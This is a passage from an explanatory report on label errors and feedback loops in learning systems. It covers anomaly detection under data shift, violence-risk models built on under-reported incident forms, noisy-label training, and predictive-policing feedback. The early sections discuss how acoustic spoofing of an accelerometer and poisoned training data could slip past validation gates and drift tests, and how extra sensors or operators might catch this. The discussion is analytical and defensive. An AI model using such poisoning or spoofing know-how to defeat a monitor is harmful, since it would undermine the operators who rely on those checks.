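A validation gate would miss the second sub-model unless its reference set included recordings of the fault, much as RONI missed targeted spam. A factory can make some fault recordings by sticking a weight on a spare fan, as the researchers did, whereas a care home cannot stage assaults to test its tablet. Even in the factory, the gate would cover only the faults that someone had thought to record.

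### Letting a server decide

Marinova, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose a system called OCLADS in *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts*. A small device with a camera looks for anomalies and sends some of its images to an edge server, a more powerful computer that supports it. The server trains a model on those images mixed with older ones, and the server, rather than the device, decides when to send the device a new version.

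To decide whether to send the new model, the server compares the latest batch of images with the previous one. A model trained on older data scores how familiar each image is, and the server measures how much the scores differ between the two batches. It then shuffles the images between the batches many times, measuring the difference after each shuffle. If about 5% or fewer of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the original, the server treats the data as having shifted and sends the new model.

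The team simulated shifts by adding fog, frost, noise or brightness to two public image collections.

| Image collection | Batches | Real shifts | Shifts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 755 | 54 | 39 | 35 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 997 | 73 | 51 | 47 |

The server detected about 70% of the shifts. False alarms accounted for nearly half of the updates and occurred in about 5% of the batches without a shift, as expected from a 5% cut-off. They did little harm in this simulation because all the training labels were correct, so an unnecessary update still delivered a sound model. If an attacker had poisoned the training data, each false alarm would have been another chance for the poison to reach the device.

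Moving the vibration monitor's decision to a server would provide room to store readings and old versions of the model. An engineer could then find the false readings, delete them and retrain the model.

OCLADS also requires labels, either from people or from a later independent check, and Marinova and colleagues assume these will be correct and arrive in time. Whether labelling would stop the sound attack depends on how the person checks the readings. An engineer who looked only at the false readings would see what appeared to be an unbalanced fan and label them as a fault, which would defeat the attack. But if the engineer inspected the machine, they would find it healthy and label the same readings "normal", and the poisoned data would enter training.

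The server would still depend on the accelerometer. It would probably detect the sound as a shift, but its test cannot identify the cause. Researchers have proved that in some settings no test on the data alone can separate poisoning from real drift. The OCLADS test also controls only when the server sends out a model. The server trains on everything it receives, so poisoned data that the test missed would still affect the next model sent to the device. The device would be better protected if OCLADS kept suspicious batches out of training until someone had checked them.

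### A second sensor, or a question for the operator

A second sensor could supply some of the missing evidence. Xiao and colleagues note that different motion sensors usually resonate at different frequencies, which makes it hard to fool several at once. But they also describe studies in which attackers took control of an estimate combined from several sensors by fooling only the most heavily weighted one. Kravchik and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that extra sensors guard against breakdowns but not targeted attacks, because the sensors usually share a location, a level of protection and a supplier.

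A sensor that measures something other than movement would be harder to fool with sound. ROHM's *Solist-AI algorithm and learning, AxlCORE-ODL features* (2025) gives an example that combines vibration with the electric current a motor draws. Sound aimed at an accelerometer should leave the current unchanged. A monitor could therefore add a sub-model only if both vibration and current had changed, which would probably have blocked the imitated fault while still admitting a new speed setting. But it would also have rejected the legitimate change in the tests by Sunaga and colleagues, because a nearby ventilation fan alters the vibration readings but not the current.

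An operator could resolve such cases. In the attack experiment, the machine ran in one mode during training, but the monitor ended up with two sub-models. Displaying the number of sub-models might have exposed the attack to anyone who knew how the machine had been running.

The operator would be more likely to catch the attack if the monitor asked whether anyone had changed the machine's speed or moved it during training than if it asked whether the machine was healthy. Asked about its health, the operator would look at the machine and answer yes, and the false sub-model would stay. Before retraining on a sudden rise in incidents, a care-home tablet could likewise ask whether new residents had arrived.

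## Violence reports on psychiatric wards: missing and mistaken labels

A model that predicts violence has to learn from what staff wrote down, because nobody can go back and check a past shift the way an operator can check a fan. Researchers in the Netherlands have trained such models on the records of the psychiatry department at University Medical Center Utrecht. None of the models retrained itself on a ward, but their labels came from forms that staff filled in after an incident, much as carers would on the invented care-home tablet.

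### How an incident became a label

Mosteiro, Rijcken and colleagues (2020), in *Making sense of violence risk predictions using clinical notes*, assembled 4,280 admission periods from 2,892 patients. An admission period is the time a patient spends on one ward. The model uses notes that nurses and doctors wrote in the four weeks before the period began and on its first day. The label is positive if the patient was involved in a violent incident over roughly the next four weeks, and 425 periods (about 10%) have a positive label.

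In *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019) used earlier records from the same department. Staff had to report every violent incident. Those involved described what happened and scored its severity on the Staff Observation Aggression Scale–Revised (SOAS-R), a standard one-page form. Verbal threats counted, but self-harm and vandalism did not. The researchers labelled an admission "violent" if it had at least one form in the four weeks, however mild the incident, and "non-violent" if it had none.

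The tablet treats a missing report in the same way, but the ward labels cover a longer window, so a missing report is less likely to make them wrong. Suppose staff record each incident with a probability of one half. If a patient is involved in three incidents, the chance that at least one is recorded is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The tablet labels single shifts, which rarely contain more than one incident, so one lapse is enough to produce a wrong label. The calculation assumes that lapses are independent, and the longer window doesn't help when a patient has only a single mild incident.

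### Training together without sharing records

Hospitals can rarely pool psychiatric notes, for privacy reasons. Borger and colleagues used the Utrecht data to test federated learning, in which sites share model updates instead of records. They simulated two institutions by treating the acute ward for adults as "institution A" and the other three wards as "institution B".

Software turned each set of notes into 300 numbers. A central server sent the same small neural network to both institutions. Each institution trained it for one pass through its own data and returned the changed weights. The server averaged these weights and sent the result out again. The team compared this federated model with one trained on all the data in one place and with two local models. The test used 856 later admissions, 99 of them recorded as violent.

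| Model | Violent admissions caught, of 99 | False alarms, of 757 | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, institution A | 36 | 79 | 31% |
| Local, institution B | 60 | 197 | 23% |
| Federated | 58 | 142 | 29% |
| Pooled data | 58 | 136 | 30% |

Keeping the institutions' records separate barely reduced performance. It is less clear whether each institution benefited from federated training. On institution A's own patients, the federated model identified 70% of the violent admissions and the local model 46%. But the local model scored a randomly chosen violent admission above a non-violent one 80% of the time, compared with 78% for the federated model, so much of the gap in detection probably came from where each model's cut-off fell. Institution A's test set held only 37 violent admissions, and neither institution's local model was significantly worse than the federated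 one on that institution's patients.

All four models missed the same 34 violent admissions, which Borger and colleagues call worrying. The models also shared 72 false alarms, some of which may have been correct. If staff recorded only half of the violent admissions, another 99 would be among the 757 labelled "non-violent". If the federated model flagged those at the same rate as the recorded ones, 58 of its 142 apparent false alarms would be correct, and 58% of its alarms would be right instead of 29%. The test can't show whether this happened, because its labels come from the same forms as the training labels.

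Later work has not produced a model ready for use on wards. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of complex models, eight of them about inpatient violence. They rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias, found only three that had tested a model on outside data, and recommended none of the models for use. A common fault was having too few violent cases. The review cites a guideline of more than 20 cases for each input variable, so a tablet with four logged incidents would have too few for even one variable. Half of the models had fewer than 10 cases per variable. The Utrecht network had about one, with 298 violent admissions and 300 input numbers.

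### What a model learns about its own site

Menger and colleagues had data from a second hospital, in the Rotterdam area, and tested each hospital's model on the other's data. Of the recorded violent admissions in Rotterdam, the Rotterdam model identified 34% and the Utrecht model 13%. In Utrecht, the local model identified 33% and the Rotterdam model 25%. The team concluded that these results strengthen the case for training locally, which is the main argument for a device like the tablet.

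Local models may do better partly because each one learns from one site's forms and is tested on forms from the same site, so it gets credit for predicting which incidents those staff write down. Mosteiro and colleagues found that the length of the notes was among the most useful inputs, with longer notes for violent patients. Staff may write more about patients who worry them, but staff who write long notes may also be more diligent about incident forms. The two hospitals' patients also differed in age and diagnosis, and Menger and colleagues say that nobody can measure how much reporting varied between wards.

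Evidence suggests that hospitals can vary a lot in how completely they report violence. Eisele, Flammer and Steinert (2021), in *Incidents of aggression in German psychiatric hospitals*, compared ten hospitals that used the SOAS-R form. The share of cases with recorded aggression ranged from 4.2% at the hospital that had introduced the form last to 9.4% at the one that had used it since 2006. The team attributes the low figure to under-reporting, because the figures at other hospitals had risen in the years after those hospitals adopted the form.

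Veronesi, Ferrario and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Violence Monitoring to Reduce Underreporting*, found that between 2016 and 2020 yearly violence reports per 100 workers fell from 1.92 to 0.57 in one Italian hospital and rose from 0.52 to 1.0 in another. They attributed the opposite trends to changes in reporting. A model retrained each year on those records would have shown the first hospital becoming much safer.

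### How much goes unrecorded, and why

Arnetz, Hamblin and colleagues (2015), in *Underreporting of Workplace Violence*, surveyed staff in 42 higher-risk units of an American hospital system and compared each person's answers with the central incident database. Of the 275 people who said they had experienced violence in the past year, 243 (88%) had no report in the database. Sixty-three said they had filed one, but only 12 of them had.

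The 12% is a share of people, not incidents, so it does not show what share of incidents the database held. Only 22% of those surveyed replied. Huang and Glenn (2016), in *Measurement of Workplace Violence Reporting*, object that the survey defined violence unclearly and did not properly separate victims from witnesses. In support of this, among people who had just said they had experienced violence, the most common reason for not reporting it, at 30%, was that they had been neither a target nor a witness.

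Other estimates vary widely. Arnetz and colleagues cite a 1997 comparison from a psychiatric hospital, where incident reports showed 35 assault injuries per 100 employees a year and questionnaires showed 415, so the reports captured about 8%. *Critical Care Aggression and Violence Events (CAVE) Against Nurses in the ICU* (2026) cites a pooled estimate that about 47% of violence goes unreported. The Institute for Work & Health's *Understanding challenges in hospitals' workplace violence reporting systems* (2020) found that Ontario's hospital systems still missed most incidents even several years after reporting became mandatory.

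The reasons staff give for not reporting indicate which incidents go missing. In the American survey, 28% of those who gave a reason did not believe that reporting changes anything, and 13 people feared retaliation. The odds of having filed a report were about six times as high among people injured in an incident as among those who were not. *Risk Assessment of Workplace Violence Against Nurses* adds that many staff regard aggression from patients with cognitive impairment as part of the job, and that some see an assault as a reflection on their skill in preventing one. In a survey quoted in *The Challenge of Underreporting*, a page from the US public health agency CDC, 76% of emergency nurses said their decision to report would depend on whether the patient seemed responsible for the act.

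Reports are missing more often for minor incidents than for serious ones, and probably more often for incidents involving confused patients than for those involving lucid ones. This is close to the worst pattern for a care home, since many of its residents have dementia. Among the main diagnostic groups in the ordinary German wards, Eisele and colleagues recorded aggression most often in the group that includes dementia, at 26% of cases.

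### The arithmetic of missing reports

Let *p* be the true rate of incidents and *c* the probability that staff record an incident when one happens. If nobody files false reports, then

recorded rate = c × p

The invented wards below show what happens when *c* differs.

| Ward | True rate | c | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20% | 0.4 | 8% |
| South | 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
| East | 12% | 0.8 | 9.6% |

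North and South are equally violent, but South appears twice as violent because its staff report more incidents. North also appears safer than East, although North's true rate is much higher.

If *c* were 0.4 on every ward, the recorded rates would be 8%, 8% and 4.8%. Multiplying every rate by the same number keeps them in order, so a manager with one extra nurse to assign would still send the nurse to the right place. The order of two wards reverses when the ward with the lower true rate has the higher recording probability, and the recording probabilities differ by a larger factor than the true rates. Here the recording probabilities differ by a factor of 2 and the true rates by a factor of 1.7, so the order reverses.

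Even a constant *c* below 1 would delay the warning on the invented tablet, because its cut-off is fixed.

Across the four Utrecht wards, recorded violence ranged from 3% of admissions on the ward for patients over 40 to 16% on the ward for early psychosis. Only an extreme difference in reporting could explain a gap that wide. A smaller difference could explain the gap between the two acute wards, where the adult ward recorded violence in 8.9% of admissions and the adolescent ward in 12.6%. If the forms captured 57% of violent admissions on the adult ward and 80% on the adolescent ward, the true rate was about 16% on both.

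The same problem arises within a single building whenever *c* depends on the resident, the shift, the person on duty or the model's own warnings. *c* can also change from year to year, as the patient population does.

More data will not determine *c*, the share of true cases that are recorded. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, explain that without further assumptions nobody can tell a rare condition from an under-reported one. For example, a recorded rate of 8% could come from a true rate of 10% with *c* at 0.8 or a true rate of 20% with *c* at 0.4.

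Shanmugam and Pierson's method estimates only the ratio between two groups' true rates. It assumes that there are no false reports, that recording is random within each group, and that people with the same recorded characteristics face the same risk in either group. Suppose patients with similar notes have a recorded rate of 8% on one ward and 16% on another. Under those assumptions, the second ward records twice as large a share of its incidents, and doubling the first ward's figures makes the two comparable. But if the second ward is short of staff and similar patients become violent there twice as often, the correction hides a real difference in risk. The evidence on injuries and confused patients also makes it hard to believe that recording is random. Shanmugam and Pierson provide checks that can reveal a bad fit, but passing them does not prove that the assumptions are true.

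### When false reports outnumber real ones

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, as when a carer logs a near miss as a fall. Let *f* be the probability that a case without an incident gets recorded as one. Then

recorded rate = c × p + f × (1 − p)

In 1,000 shifts with a true rate of 1%, *c* at 0.8 and *f* at 2%, staff record 8 of the 10 real incidents and about 20 false ones on the 990 quiet shifts. The log therefore contains about 28 incidents, a rate of 2.8%. Most are false because the 2% error rate applies to 99 times as many shifts as had a real incident. With the same error rates and a true rate of 20%, the log would contain 176 incidents, 160 of them real.

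False reports also make wards harder to compare. If a second ward has a true rate of 2% and the same error rates, its recorded rate is 3.6%. Its true rate is twice the first ward's, but its recorded rate is only about 1.3 times as high. The wards still rank in the right order as long as they share the same *c* and *f*, and *c* is larger than *f*. If the second ward has more careful staff and an *f* of 0.5%, its recorded rate drops to 2.1% and it appears safer than the first.

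Someone who knew both error rates could work backwards:

true rate = (recorded rate − f) / (c − f)

For a rare event, the estimated event rate depends heavily on the false-report rate, *f*. In the first example, setting *f* to its correct value of 2% gives the true event rate of 1%. Setting *f* to 1% would give an event rate of 2.3%, and setting it to 2.5% would give 0.4%. Few care homes could measure their false-report rate to within half a percentage point.

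### Auditing a sample

The direct way to estimate *c* is to compare what happened on some shifts with what was logged. In *Frequency and severity of aggressive incidents in acute psychiatric wards in Switzerland*, two of the researchers checked nurses' shift reports covering 573 treatment days against the SOAS-R forms. They found 11 incidents without a form, none of them severe. They estimated that about 280 milder incidents were missing from the whole study, against 681 recorded, so roughly 30% of the mild ones went unrecorded.

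That estimate seems to count only the four incidents that clearly met the form's definition of aggression. Counting all 11 would raise the number missing to about 800, more than the number recorded. Auditors therefore need a firm definition of an incident before they start. Even then, checking the forms against shift reports will miss any incident that staff left out of both.

The audit has to include shifts with no report, because checking only the filed reports shows how many are false but can't be used to estimate *c*. This makes auditing slow in a small home. Suppose an audit finds 20 real incidents, 14 of which are in the log. The best estimate of *c* is 0.7, but the 95% range is about 0.48 to 0.85, so a recorded rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 12% to 21%. At a true rate of 10%, finding 20 incidents would take about 200 evenings of auditing, and the staff and their habits might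 change in that time.

### Training methods that distrust labels

Researchers in continual learning try to limit the damage from wrong labels during training, including the mislabelled examples that a replay buffer keeps reusing.

In the doctoral thesis *Learning under Noise and Compositionality*, Millunzi uses forgetting to find mislabelled examples. The system stops replaying the buffer for a while and measures how the model's error on each stored example changes. The error tends to rise quickly on mislabelled examples, which fit badly with what else the model has learned, and to stay low on correct ones. The system uses this difference to decide which examples to keep, then restores the model to its earlier state. A second rule is meant to keep correct but difficult examples, which can look mislabelled. Later tests in the thesis include both human and artificial labelling errors.

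Other methods look for labels that seem out of place. *ErrorEraser* (2025) estimates how the data are distributed, picks out examples whose labels look improbable and adjusts the model to remove what it learned from them. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) uses neighbouring examples to guide replay. In tests with up to 60% of labels wrong, adding it to three replay methods improved all of them at moderate and high noise, but with cleaner labels the benefit depended on the method.

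Those tests used symmetric noise, in which errors fall at random on every class. Under-reporting causes errors in only one direction, because shifts that had an incident are labelled as having none. If 10% of shifts have an incident and staff record half of them, only 5% of all labels are wrong, but half of the incidents are missing from the data. By the standards of these experiments, a dataset with 5% of its labels wrong is fairly clean, and close to the range where the gains were least reliable.

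Checking a label against its neighbours also works poorly when errors follow a pattern. The method assumes that most labels near any given case are correct, which is false for any kind of incident that staff usually leave out. If staff seldom report aggression from residents with dementia, for example, the shifts most similar to one with an unreported incident are also labelled "quiet", so the wrong label looks right. When a new carer does report such an incident, the software may treat the correct label as an error and discard it.

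### Second reporters and later labels

A second person could keep a separate record of each shift. Whether this helps depends on how the device combines the two records. The table uses the same example of 1,000 shifts with 10 real incidents, assuming that both people have the same error rates as before and make their errors independently.

| Device counts an incident when | Real incidents logged | False incidents logged |
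|---|---|---|
| The only reporter logs it | 8 | 20 |
| Either of two reporters logs it | 9.6 | 39 |
| Both reporters log it | 6.4 | 0.4 |

When events are rare, requiring both reports to agree makes the log far cleaner but misses more incidents. Where *c* is low and false reports are few, accepting either report makes more sense.

Comparing two carers' records also gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed. If one carer logs 12 incidents, another logs 10, and 6 appear in both, the second carer caught half of the first one's incidents. If that carer caught half of all incidents, there were 20 in total, 4 of which are in neither record. But colleagues tend to overlook the same things, and if both ignore mild incidents, their records will agree well and the estimate will be too low.

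When people tell someone else about an incident instead of entering it in the database themselves, that person has to enter it. In the American hospital system, 111 of the 243 people with no report in the database had told someone, usually a supervisor. Hospital policy required supervisors to enter such incidents within 24 hours.

Delaying the label is easier. After the two Italian hospitals introduced a new reporting system, staff filed half of their reports on the day of the incident and 75% within 72 hours. A tablet that retrained every night would at first mislabel half of the eventually reported incidents as quiet shifts. Waiting three days would halve that error, and leaving out the latest three evenings would hardly matter in a log of 40.

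*SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to software that detects malicious programs. The system holds new examples back from the replay buffer for a fixed period. This helps if labels become more accurate with time, as verdicts on suspicious programs often do when analysts learn more about them. But waiting will not produce a report that a carer never intended to file.

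Hospitals can also raise *c*. The Italian reporting system, which included a standard form and staff training, nearly doubled the number of reports from earlier years. In the German hospitals, staff representatives began urging colleagues to fill in the form once they saw that the statistics documented how dangerous the work was. A care home could also have staff confirm at the end of a shift if nothing happened, so that the device can leave shifts with neither a report nor a confirmation out of training instead of counting them as free of incidents.

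Better reporting would still cause errors in a device that has no record of the change. If *c*, the proportion of incidents reported, rises from 0.4 to 0.8 on a ward with a true rate of 20%, the recorded rate doubles from 8% to 16% even though the true rate hasn't changed. The log should therefore include the date of any new form or training, and the device should not pool shifts from before and after that date as if they had been recorded in the same way.

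## Crime forecasts that decide which incidents are recorded

Nobody used the psychiatric models on a ward, so their predictions couldn't affect what staff wrote down. Police departments have used crime forecasts since the early 2010s, and a forecast can change the records directly because it determines where officers look.

PredPol was for years the most widely used forecasting software in American policing. It divided a city into boxes 500 feet across and marked those with the highest predicted crime for extra patrols on each shift. Its developers borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks:

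predicted rate in a box = background rate + a contribution from each recent crime there, which fades with time

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports an objection to this borrowing. Seismographs detect earthquakes wherever they happen, but officers notice crimes only where they go.

Much crime data, however, doesn't depend on officers noticing anything. A *reported* incident is one that a resident tells the police about, and a *discovered* incident is one that officers come across on patrol. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene report about 6%. The mix varies by offence because burglary victims usually have a reason to call, while drug possession rarely comes to light unless an officer searches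 someone.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the loop with a simple model. A police department has one patrol and two districts, A and B. The model represents each recorded incident as a ball in an urn, labelled with the incident's district.

1. Each day, the department draws a ball at random and sends the patrol to the district on the label.
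2. It puts the ball back.
3. The patrol finds an incident with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
4. If it finds one, the department adds another ball with the same label. Nobody records anything in the other district.

The aim is to match each district's share of patrols to its share of crime. In the invented run below, a patrol has a 50% chance of finding an incident in each district, but district A starts with six balls and district B with four.

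| Day | Chance that the patrol goes to A | Patrol goes to | Incident found | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | Yes | 7 A, 4 B |
| 2 | 64% | A | No | 7 A, 4 B |
| 3 | 64% | A | Yes | 8 A, 4 B |
| 4 | 67% | B | Yes | 8 A, 5 B |
| 5 | 62% | A | Yes | 9 A, 5 B |

The districts are equally dangerous, but three of the four new records come from district A, which now has a 64% chance of getting the next patrol.

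Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that, when the true rates are equal, A's share of the balls eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. The department's records therefore never show that the rates are equal, however long it keeps patrolling. If the urn starts with six balls for A and four for B, A's final share averages 60%, and in about one run in four B ends up with more of the patrols. If it starts with one ball each, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

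A simulation of PredPol itself produced a similar result. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Chapman and colleagues, who scattered crimes at random and sent patrols to the ten top-ranked areas. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback.

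When the true rates differ, the urn ends up sending every patrol to the district with the higher rate. If A's rate is 10% and B's is 11%, B should get about 52% of the patrols, but its share tends to 100%. Let *x* be A's current share of the balls. A's share of the balls that the department adds next is, on average,

(10 × x) / (10 × x + 11 × (1 − x))

This is always a little less than *x*, so each addition tends to pull A's share down, and nothing pulls it back up.

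The theorem gives the eventual outcome but not the time needed to reach it, which can be very long. If each district starts with ten balls and the rates are 10% and 11%, B's share would take roughly four decades of daily patrols to move from 50% to 60%. Luck in the early draws typically moves it by about as much, in either direction. The process is faster when the rates are further apart, or when the department discards old records so that new ones keep their influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They gave each ball a 1% daily chance of disappearing and compared the two districts with the most past records. Within 1,000 days, almost all the patrols went to the busier district, which should have received 56.7% of them.

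### Adding reports from residents

Residents of both districts can call the police whether or not a patrol is there. In the fuller model, the department therefore adds balls each day for incidents reported in either district, but adds balls for discovered incidents only where the patrol went. The table applies this model to an invented case in which the crime rate is 10% in A and 20% in B, so B should get 66.7% of the patrols.

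| Weight given to residents' reports | Weight given to discovered incidents | Share of patrols that B ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 10% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

Even a few reports from residents stop the runaway, because A keeps gaining balls without any patrols. The error disappears only when the department ignores discovered incidents or when the districts have the same rate, in which case there is little to forecast. Ensign and colleagues stress that the error remains, but the table shows how small it can be. Burglary forecasts, which are based mostly on victims' calls, belong near the bottom of the table, and forecasts of drug offences near the top.

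All of these figures assume that residents of both districts report the same fraction of crimes.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

The proposed correction is to record a smaller share of the incidents discovered in places where a patrol was more likely to be. After a patrol finds an incident, the department draws a second ball and records the incident only if that ball carries the other district's label.

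Suppose districts A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and 90% of patrols go to A. Over 1,000 days, the patrol visits A 900 times and finds 90 incidents, and it visits B 100 times and finds 10. The department discards an incident if the second draw matches its district. That happens nine times in ten for A, so the department keeps about 9 of the 90 incidents. It happens one time in ten for B, so the department keeps about 9 of the 10, and the records show equal crime in both districts.

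The same thing happens at any patrol share. If A's share of the balls is *x*, the chance of adding a ball on a given day is

for A: x × (rate in A) × (1 − x)

for B: (1 − x) × (rate in B) × x

The factor *x* × (1 − *x*) appears in both lines, so it cancels when the department compares the districts, leaving only the true rates. Residents' reports don't go through this filter, because patrols don't produce them.

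In the example, the department throws away 82 of its 100 records. Ensign and colleagues point out that it could instead keep them all and divide each area's count by the probability of a patrol there. The 90 incidents in A would then count as 90 / 0.9, or 100, and the 10 in B as 10 / 0.1, also 100. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be in the sample.

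The correction works without changing the forecasting software, because it only filters the data going in. When the team ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland estimates 300 times, each for a simulated year, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely between runs. The corrected forecasts stayed around the right share but were still noisy.

The method would be harder to use in a real department. The records would have to show whether an officer discovered each incident or a resident reported it. Every area would also need some chance of being patrolled. The simulation chose the district by random draw, but PredPol's customers sent officers to a fixed number of top-ranked boxes, and no weighting can recover incidents from a box that nobody visited. Ensign and colleagues also warn that the method may fail if discovered and reported incidents don't follow the true crime rates.

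### Drug records in Oakland

The Oakland estimates came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, whose article *To predict and serve?* (2016) first made the loop widely known. To measure drug crime without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population matching Oakland's residents. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

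Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have directed patrols at Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about equal. The forecasts in this first test used the lopsided police records without any feedback. To study feedback, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra records into the next day's forecast. The extra records steadily widened the gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted areas and those elsewhere.

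The 20% figure and the idea that national patterns of drug use hold in Oakland were both assumptions. The Markup (2021), a news site that later analysed real PredPol forecasts, noted that the study had not used real forecasts. PredPol said that it did not use drug offences or arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the study's data were a version of the department's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified language. That answers only part of the objection, because drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police. The Oakland result is good evidence about forecasts of offences that police discover themselves, but weak evidence about forecasts of burglary.

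### When victims report unequally

Forecasts based only on victims' reports can still be wrong. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of people had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police.

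The team generated six years of crimes to match these figures, then deleted the unreported ones. They trained a model like PredPol's on about four years of the data and had it pick 50 hot spots a day, each one kilometre square, over 189 days. They repeated the simulation 50 times. The model gave each district about the right number of hot spots when it was trained on every crime, but training it on reported crimes alone moved hot spots towards districts where victims reported more.

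| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Predicted hot spots, as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126% |

As with the hypothetical psychiatric wards, the place with the higher true rate looked safer because a smaller share of its incidents was reported. A simple moving average produced a similar distortion, so the problem wasn't specific to the aftershock model.

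The simulation contained no patrols, so it had no feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues' correction would not help, because it does not adjust residents' reports. Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of predicted hot spots per district closer to the true number, but they were often in the wrong squares, because the division raises the prediction for every square in a district by the same factor. Finding the right squares would require a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

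An easier check is to compare an area's records with those of similar areas, as *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes. An auditor could use an unusual profile to decide where to look, but according to the paper, the comparison does not measure how much crime is missing from the records.

### What happened in the field

The strongest evidence against the critics comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes without knowing whether the algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly,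 either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were nearly the same on both kinds of day, but arrests were about twice as common inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts'.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
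| North Hollywood (adjusted for fewer algorithm days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm's better choice of boxes to patrol, because arrests per recorded crime did not rise significantly. This explanation is plausible, but if officers record more crimes where they patrol, this ratio would hide part of the patrols' effect on arrests.

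The trial could show whether switching from analysts to the algorithm changed who was arrested that day, but not whether the analysts' maps were fair to begin with. It also could not detect a slow feedback loop, because the same divisions alternated between the two maps and any distortion in the records would have affected both. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, the offences for which the urn model predicts the least trouble. Akpinar and colleagues also note that the trial's researchers had ties to PredPol.

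In a Pittsburgh trial, officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell. Patrols like those would produce almost no data for a model trained on arrests.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to measuring the feedback loop. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to its PredPol settings, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without instructions to patrol them. With instructions, serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%. Calls about gunshots rose by more than 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, against an average of 0.49.

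Both kinds of record were inputs to the forecast, so the same patrols could make a box look safer by one measure and more dangerous by the other. Jabri also found tentative signs of more traffic incidents, which officers mostly discover themselves. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in and around the boxes, with no matching fall for Black people. Jabri had no record of where officers went, so the estimates describe the effect of marking a box for patrol.

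Replacing the algorithm with a simpler map would not remove the loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, retraining each day on crimes that patrols detected and, in half the scenarios, crimes that residents reported. Ordinary hot-spot maps, which only show where recorded crime is dense, developed biases similar to PredPol's. PredPol detected the most crime in seven of eight scenarios and was usually fairer over the 300 days, but the team warns that its bias grew faster and might become worse in a longer run. The gap in patrols between Black and white neighbourhoods, however, usually changed fastest with a map based on the latest month of crime. Some simulations drifted towards over-policing white neighbourhoods. The loop amplifies whatever imbalance it starts with, which may differ between cities such as Oakland and Baltimore.

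### Where these systems stand

Standalone crime-forecasting products are now much less common. According to *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review by the American think tank R Street, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing that year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica. An analysis of about 23,600 of its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, has since taken over Geolitica's clients and includes forecasting in a wider set of products.

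Police still use crime forecasts. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example. Many American departments now pool their data in software for real-time crime centres. Anderson (2026), in *Flock is catching flak*, describes this software as a powerful and sometimes overlooked form of surveillance. When forecasts are one feature among many in such software, outsiders will find it harder to tell which records a patrol produced.

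### An alert that sends staff to look

Alerts on the invented care-home tablet direct staff much as the patrol map directs police. Suppose the tablet tracks two corridors, each with a true incident rate of 10% per evening, and issues an alert when a corridor's recorded rate is above 8%. Staff record 90% of incidents when an alert sends them to check, and 50% otherwise.

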